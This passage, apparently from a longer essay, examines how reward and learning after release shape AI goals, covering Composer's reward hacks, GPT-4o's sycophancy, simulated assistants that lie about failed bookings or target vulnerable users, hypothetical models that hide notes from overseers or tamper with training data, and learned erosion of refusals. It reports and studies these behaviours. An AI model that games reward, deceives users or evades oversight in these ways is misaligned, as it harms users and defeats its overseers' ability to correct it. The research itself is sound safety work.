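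Composer could have learned to make broken calls on hard tasks without having "figured out", as Jackson and colleagues put it, that a deliberately broken call would never bring a negative reward. It only had to distinguish hard tasks from easy ones and occasionally make a broken call, which training would then reinforce. A model that understood its reward and wanted more of it would have done the same, and would also have stopped once Cursor fixed the reward. The hacks therefore show that reward shaped what Composer did in use, but not that Composer represented reward or wanted it.

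Cassano says in his interview that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and will then try tricks it has learned for getting more reward there. This could be reward-seeking that appears only when the model thinks it is in training, or a set of habits tied to the simulations in which they increased its reward. Cassano gives no figures that would help decide between the two explanations.

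### When users reward the wrong thing

The claim that users expose reward hacks holds only if the reward captures what users want, as Jackson and colleagues themselves state. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, though each had looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

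A small addition to a reward can reverse which answer wins. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on thumbs gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a share w of the total, the honest answer leads by

0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w

Flattery wins once w passes one third. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

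Users in a small trial before the release seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. This gives some support to Cursor's claim, because a few days of wide use revealed what the trial had missed. But the users whose ratings had helped cause the problem were also part of the test that failed to detect it.

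Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced a more extreme version of this in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly trained small open models on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant lower when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip.

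In another scenario, users asked a chatbot for support with problems such as drug use. Williams and colleagues made 2% of these users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise that 2% and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A random sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of the affected users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also mostly failed to detect the change. Mixing in safety training improved the model's scores on those tests but did little to reduce the behaviour.

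Williams and colleagues also let one of the trained models reason in writing before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good, and rarely gave an openly harmful motive. The researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The experiment involved no real users, so it shows that training on feedback can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so in a real product.

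*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower loop with real users. Meta built 15 versions of a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, training them on data that included live conversations. In week-long trials, seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased how much people used the product. The exception was version 12, which reduced the amount of use among people who used the product at all by 2.9%. A reward model trained on user conversations had given its replies a preference rate of 70.7% over the previous version's, well above the usual 50 to 65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations from inside the company, gave them a rate of only 43.7%. Meta has since treated a preference rate above 65% as a warning sign.

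Nie and colleagues also found that users' thumbs ratings were a poor reward. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model is thanking them and wishing them good night, so training on these ratings favours flattery. They rarely give one for a clarifying question, so the training also favours long answers over questions. Composer's reward, by contrast, favoured questions too much. Meta used predictions of users' reactions to help select examples for the model to imitate, but not as a direct reward in RL.

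*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) notes that in 2025 Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict positive reactions in a live product, which brought both an improvement and pressure towards reward hacking. The 2026 method instead predicts several user behaviours separately, so that a developer can see which is raising the score.

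### One network and many users

A series of successive versions is the closest parallel to a person in these systems, because each version inherits the previous one's weights and reward keeps changing them. Each version's own weights are frozen. If a programmer spends an afternoon correcting Composer, their reactions can change only a later version's weights, which thousands of other users will also have shaped.

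People are rewarded for their own actions and then live with the results. Someone who lies to a friend to keep an evening pleasant may lose the friend. When the simulated booking assistant lied, it received a good rating and the conversation ended. Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a fault that surfaces six months later would probably not lower its reward. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but more informative as agents take on longer tasks, which would make the reward more like the consequences that people face.

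Pooling feedback from many users also changes what reward can teach. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. A network that learns from millions of people can learn to treat each kind of user differently, as the model in the support scenario did with its vulnerable 2%. A person learns to get along with only a few hundred people, and if they treated one acquaintance in fifty that way, the others might hear about it.

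These systems' rewards are less stable than a person's. On live-chat data from its own period, Meta's September 2024 reward model correctly predicted which of two replies people would prefer 61% of the time. On the next three batches of data, the latest from December, its accuracy was 50 to 51%, no better than guessing. Meta had to keep retraining the reward model along with the chat model. People's tastes change too, but they respond to sugar and pain in much the same way for decades.

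Developers can also undo a model's learning, whereas nobody can return a person to an earlier state. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o within about a day, and Cursor discards an update that fails its tests. A series of model versions therefore depends on both reward and the developer's choices about which changes to keep. If such a series never became reward-seeking, those choices might be the reason, rather than anything about learning from reward.

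### What successive versions could reveal

The commercial results from Tab and Lyft support the case that Behdin and colleagues make for learning in use, but they don't show whether continued reward changes what a model aims at. To find out, researchers would have to follow one line of versions for months and test, say, every hundredth version with the grader-gap method that Højmark and colleagues applied to o3. A gap that kept growing would mean the model was becoming more responsive to what it believed its grader wanted.

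They would also need a comparison line that had as many updates but no reward. If the gap grew equally in both lines, reward would not be the cause. Ye and colleagues have a method that could provide this comparison, because it changes the weights without using any score, but so far they have tried it only on two simple text games.

A habit can spread through live training without being rewarded, as one of Meta's experiments showed. The researchers removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model was copying and exaggerating the style of earlier messages in the conversations.

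Researchers could also use the hacks that Cursor has already fixed to test whether a model seeks reward. They could train copies of a later Composer on documents saying that Cursor had gone back to discarding broken tool calls. A reward-seeking model would then have a reason to start making broken calls again on hard tasks, unlike a model that had only picked up the habit and then lost it.

Researchers could also plant a new loophole in the reward for a closed test version of the model and count how many updates the model needed to find it. Later versions might find it sooner because they learn faster in general, so the researchers would also measure how quickly each version learned an equally complicated but harmless trick for the same reward. If later versions got quicker at finding loopholes but not at learning harmless tricks, continued reward would be teaching the model to look for weaknesses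 in its grader.

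## How learning after release could change an AI system's goals

Researchers don't yet have the evidence to show how years of learning on the job would change an AI agent's goals, so they have to reason about what might happen. Subramani, Arike and colleagues try to do this in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of essays. One of the essays, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways a system's goals could change after release: its job may reward the wrong things, it may rethink its own values, or copies of it may pass values to one another.

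### What the job rewards

Before release, a developer can remove exercises that reward cheating and add training in good conduct. If the model keeps learning from its work after release, its training data comes from that work, and success at the job becomes the new objective.

Subramani and colleagues compare this with how jobs change people. People whose employers reward billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time. People in sales or negotiation often get better at manipulating others, and those rewarded for engagement may drift towards attention-grabbing material at the expense of truth.

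These are analogies, and the essay cites no measurements for them. Manipulative people may be drawn to sales in the first place, which could explain some of the effect. But the comparison could also understate the risk for an AI agent, because an agent that learns only from its job lacks the other influences a person has. A lawyer who pads her hours, for example, goes home to people who reward her for other things and would think less of her if they knew.

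The essay's example is *OpenClaw-RL*, in which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model while simulated users worked with it. Another language model played a student who wanted homework done without signs of AI, such as bold type, numbered lists or boxed answers, and who asked for a rewrite whenever an answer looked machine-made. A grader used each reaction to score the previous answer as +1, 0 or −1. It also turned any useful correction into a hint, and training moved the model towards what it would have written if given that hint. After 11.6 sessions on average, the model's first replies satisfied the student three times in a row. While learning to disguise AI-written homework, the same weights were also learning from a simulated teaching assistant who used the model to grade homework.

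Plain formatting is harmless in itself, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model acquired a goal of hiding AI use. But the reward depended only on whether each user was satisfied, and none of the users cared whether the student had done the work.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models on whichever of their own sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts a simulated audience preferred. They then measured the models' success and checked their writing for five kinds of misconduct, such as false claims about a product. Misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct, even though the models were told to be truthful. The rate of disinformation in one model's social media posts rose the most, from 1.66% to 4.79%. In the other model's posts, it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

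Under one training method, the first model's rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but the audience preferred its new pitches to the old ones only 50.08% of the time. Some of the dishonesty may therefore have been a side effect of training rather than a way to win over the audience. El and Zou also trained each model only briefly, so their results cannot show whether the problem would grow over years.

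A bad habit that a model learns in one job may spread to others. El and Zou cite work by Betley and colleagues in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples made models behave harmfully in unrelated situations. Subramani and colleagues write that jobs lasting weeks may push a model towards planning for distant results. A model that moves through many jobs, each with its own measure of success, might also learn a general habit of looking for the measure first.

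### When a system rethinks its values

People sometimes reorganise their values by thinking about them. Someone may notice that many of their ordinary moral intuitions concern welfare, and become a utilitarian who cares above all about maximising it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom Subramani and colleagues quote, calls this value systematization. The agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. The result can be admirable, such as extending concern to animals, or appalling, such as deciding that mass killing would be a good way to end suffering.

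Subramani and colleagues expect that AI agents' work will prompt them to do this too. A model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will face cases where it cannot be all three, and may respond by ranking one above the others. A developer may also ask a model to reflect. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and endorse them.

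New beliefs can change values as well. The philosopher Derek Parfit came to think that only psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time. He then argued that it is incoherent to care greatly about your own future welfare but not at all about other people's.

Memory lets an agent keep conclusions it reaches during a conversation. Suppose an agent at an insurance company finds that honesty with customers conflicts with its instructions. It decides that loyalty to the company comes first and records this in a note. In any later session where it reads the note, the agent starts from that conclusion, without the doubts that preceded it.

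Several researchers disagree with Subramani and colleagues about how much agents will reflect on their goals, since an agent can think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether it is worth reaching. Subramani and colleagues reply in their essay that planning already involves questioning subgoals, so a capable agent will have the habit of questioning goals. They admit that this habit might not extend to the agent's highest aims.

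People have some protection from their own conclusions. Someone who accepts Parfit's argument still feels their own toothache and not a stranger's, and their brain still rewards them for food and company. Frozen weights may similarly protect an agent that learns only through notes, because its trained habits stay the same. An agent that trained its weights on its own conclusions would have less of this protection.

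### A reward-seeker with no reward in sight

Alex Mallen argues that reward-seeking is unstable during deployment, because a model that expects no reward may start to reflect on what it wants. Mallen thinks a capable model may notice that a lot depends on the answer and could settle on an ambitious long-term aim. Such an aim could also come from an unusually ambitious assignment, or from a cover-up in which hiding one failure requires hiding others.

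This could be very rare and still matter. If it happened in one conversation in a million, ten million conversations would produce about ten cases.

What follows depends on memory. A model that wants only the reward for its present task has no reason to leave messages for later copies. A model with a long-term aim does, because later copies could continue the work. Let R be the average number of later sessions that adopt an aim because of one session that held it. Starting from a single session, the expected number in the nth round is

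Rⁿ

If R is 1.5, the tenth round has about 58 such sessions. If R is 0.8, the aim dies out after reaching about five sessions on average, including the first. For a short-term wish for reward, R may be close to zero, so memory could favour long-term aims even if they were much less common at the start.

In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Mallen imagines an AI system that dislikes how its developer treats AI welfare. Usually it does something trivial about this, such as replacing filler text in its processing with something more pleasant. Occasionally it leaves a note for later copies in a memory that people cannot read. The concern grows from copy to copy, until some copies secretly tamper with the data for training the next model. Mallen allows that the motive might be justified. He also calls the risk speculative and says there are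 no clear examples yet.

In the closest examples so far, people act as go-betweens. Subramani and colleagues cite Adele Lopez's account of chatbot personas that persuade users to post prompts online that other users can paste into their own chats to bring up the same persona.

In the comments on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, one reader doubted that power-seeking would spread through memory. The reader argued that selection among text memories is weaker and more benign than RL, so these memories are very unlikely to make a model seek power if RL has not. The reader expected memory to spread faults that developers already see in training, such as careless work and reward hacking.

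Mallen replied that the work a model does in deployment persists, while almost nothing it does in training outlasts the episode. Suppose a developer gives a model a long research project and keeps training it on the results, and the model sees that it could score well by cheating. If it works honestly, training may replace it with a version that cheats, so it has a reason to deceive the training process to finish the project properly. The reader accepted that long-term thinking comes more naturally in deployment, but still thought it would be very hard to find text that turned a current model with fixed weights into a schemer.

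*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports early experiments in which accumulating memories was enough to weaken an agent's safety training and produce reward hacking during deployment. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes how this could happen to a medical assistant. A user mentions that caffeine relieves headaches and responds well to the assistant's answer, so the assistant stores the tip. The tip looks more like established evidence each time the assistant retrieves it. Although the weights are frozen, the user's approval acts like reward because it helps determine which memories the assistant keeps.

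### Wireheading and access to reward

One reader of *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* thought it odd that the essay left out wireheading. The reader considered wireheading quite likely in continual learners, given how much current models already hack their reward in other ways.

Subramani and colleagues replied that they should have mentioned continual learning, but that it seemed less central than their other concerns. A model can have enough access to its reward mechanism to hijack it during ordinary training, before release, and a continual learner does not necessarily have that access. They agreed that continual learning makes access more likely, because a developer might give the agent control of the mechanism or the agent might learn enough about it to take control.

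An agent that cannot access its reward cannot wirehead, however long it learns. If it does gain access, its first success strengthens the habit of wireheading only if it is still learning. An agent that chooses which of its experiences to train on already controls part of its reward mechanism, even if its developer doesn't see it that way.

### Why tests made before release say less

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, to show how a system can drift from the version its developer tested. CodeBot's weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, it refuses to write malware. Over six months, it gets better at exploiting software vulnerabilities by learning from security researchers who discuss them. It also learns to refuse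 less, because programmers who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose and are pleased when it complies.

A reward based on user satisfaction cannot correct an AI system's tendency to give in when people object. Suppose that 99 of every 100 people who object are honest and one is an attacker. Giving in pleases all 100, so training also rewards the system for giving in to the attacker.

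Small risks also add up. Suppose a system updates every five hours, as Composer did at its fastest, and each update has a 0.1% chance of damaging its refusals. Half a year contains about 876 updates, so the chance of damage at some point is

1 − 0.999⁸⁷⁶ ≈ 0.58

Cursor's tests before each release could catch such damage if they covered refusals. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026), the AI researcher Stephanie Chan describes a harder case, in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, for a total of 720,000 versions a day. Chan points out that current safety tests are too expensive to repeat continually, even though harmless-looking training can undo a model's safety training. In one example she cites, training on a small collection of web text turned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b back into something like a model that had only been pretrained.

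Chan and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative both warn that repeated testing creates another problem. A system that learns from everything it does will also learn from its tests, and may get better at passing them without behaving better elsewhere.

Testers can avoid this by switching off learning during the test. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose putting a system through long simulated use and pausing its learning at intervals to test it. The results would help testers map the ways its behaviour could develop, and they could also use the results to train a second model to forecast how a particular copy will change.

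They warn that forecasts may fail if small differences grow quickly. If the difference between two copies doubled every 100 conversations, it would be about 1,000 times as large after 1,000 conversations. Copies could also settle into patterns of behaviour that never appeared in the simulation. Mallen notes that a developer may be able to build an artificial memory as large as a real one, but would struggle to reproduce months in which each memory influenced what the system did and stored next.

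Chan suggests some checks that may still work, such as testing whether a relationship holds even when the right answers change. For example, traffic laws may differ in five years, but a self-driving car should still obey them equally by day and by night. She does not expect such checks to be enough.

People also change after they are tested. A surgeon who qualifies at 30 may operate for another 35 years, and hospitals rely on people changing slowly and on colleagues noticing when they do. An AI system that updates every few hours could change a great deal before anyone noticed.

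### What continued training could put right

Behdin and colleagues want AI systems to learn during use because they would perform better, but learning during use could also make them safer. When a released model misbehaves, developers now often edit its standing instructions. Subramani and colleagues suggest that quickly retraining the model on the kind of case it got wrong could be a more robust fix, but they are unsure whether methods that work well for teaching skills will work equally well for teaching good conduct.

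They also propose that developers repeat character training each day before returning the updated model to use. Character training teaches a model the traits its developer wants. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, also treats continual alignment as a separate training stage.

The benefit would depend on how strongly the job reinforces the opposite behavior. Suppose each day on a job raises the rate at which a model misreports its hours by 0.1 percentage points. Without correction, the rate would reach 18% after 180 days. If a nightly session of character training cut the rate by a tenth, it would level off at about 1%, where each session removes as much as the day adds. If the developer stopped the sessions, the rate would start rising again.

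Friends and colleagues go on rewarding people's honesty after childhood, and a grader that scored a deployed model's behavior each night could similarly go on rewarding good behavior. But a model that sought reward might learn what the grader checked and behave well only in those respects.

If an agent stores its memories as readable text, a monitor can inspect what the agent has learned as well as what it does. The reader who raised wireheading suggested that an agent's choice of what to remember might reveal its values better than its outputs do, because that choice is harder to fake. Memory could also help an agent explain its own conduct, but only if the agent is honest about what it remembers. According to Subramani and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning models lose access to their earlier reasoning after they answer, so a model may lack the record it needs to explain what it did.

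### Which updates resemble human learning

Subramani and colleagues think the risks depend heavily on the kind of update. Bounded updates keep the system from drifting arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested, and readable updates let people see what it has learned. An update may also stay with one copy of the system or reach many.

| Question about the update | An easier case to oversee | A harder case to oversee | People |
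|---|---|---|---|
| How far can the system change? | It keeps a short file of notes, and its weights are frozen | Its weights change for years without limit | They can change a great deal, usually slowly, and nobody can restore an earlier state |
| Can others read what it has learned? | It stores lessons as text | It stores lessons in weights or neural activations | Only indirectly, through what they say and do |
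| Who receives the lesson? | One copy | Every copy | One person, who can tell others |

The AI system most like a person would therefore have private, opaque, reward-driven updates with no fixed limit. It might still lack the stability of human learning. Chan notes that the brain's cortex quickly absorbs information that fits existing knowledge and takes in other information more gradually. She asks whether developers could give AI systems a similar core of values that new experience changes less easily. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that current networks have no barrier between the weights that produce safe behaviour and their other weights.

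Keeping readable notes while the weights stay frozen is less like human learning than updating the weights is. People keep diaries and follow written rules, but they can't get rid of a craving by erasing something they wrote. An operator who finds a bad note can delete it, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove one bad lesson from a network's weights. However, if files hold everything an agent has learned, the agent could copy them and start new agents with the same character without stealing any weights.

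People have no real equivalent of shared updates. Even if everyone at a company reads the same handbook, it affects each of them differently because their brains and pasts differ.

Wang and colleagues found that their model learned a user's preferences in an average of 10.3 sessions when a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher shared it, compared with 15.0 when each user trained a separate copy. Shared weights could spread a bad lesson just as quickly, including to users who had done nothing to teach it. A system that stored memories and left the weights unchanged needed about 15 sessions whether or not users shared it. For simple preferences like these, a developer would lose little by storing memories, which are easier to inspect than weight changes.

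Subramani and colleagues think that bounded, readable updates may be enough for most office jobs, but that harder problems such as cancer research might require unbounded changes to the weights. They consider it somewhat unlikely that companies will release agents with unbounded, opaque updates to the public. Companies might instead use such agents internally and regularly release tested snapshots of them. Outsiders would then have the least chance to observe the systems that changed most like people. They also expect developers of open models to release unbounded agents eventually, and if those agents proved much more capable, other companies might feel pressure to do the same.
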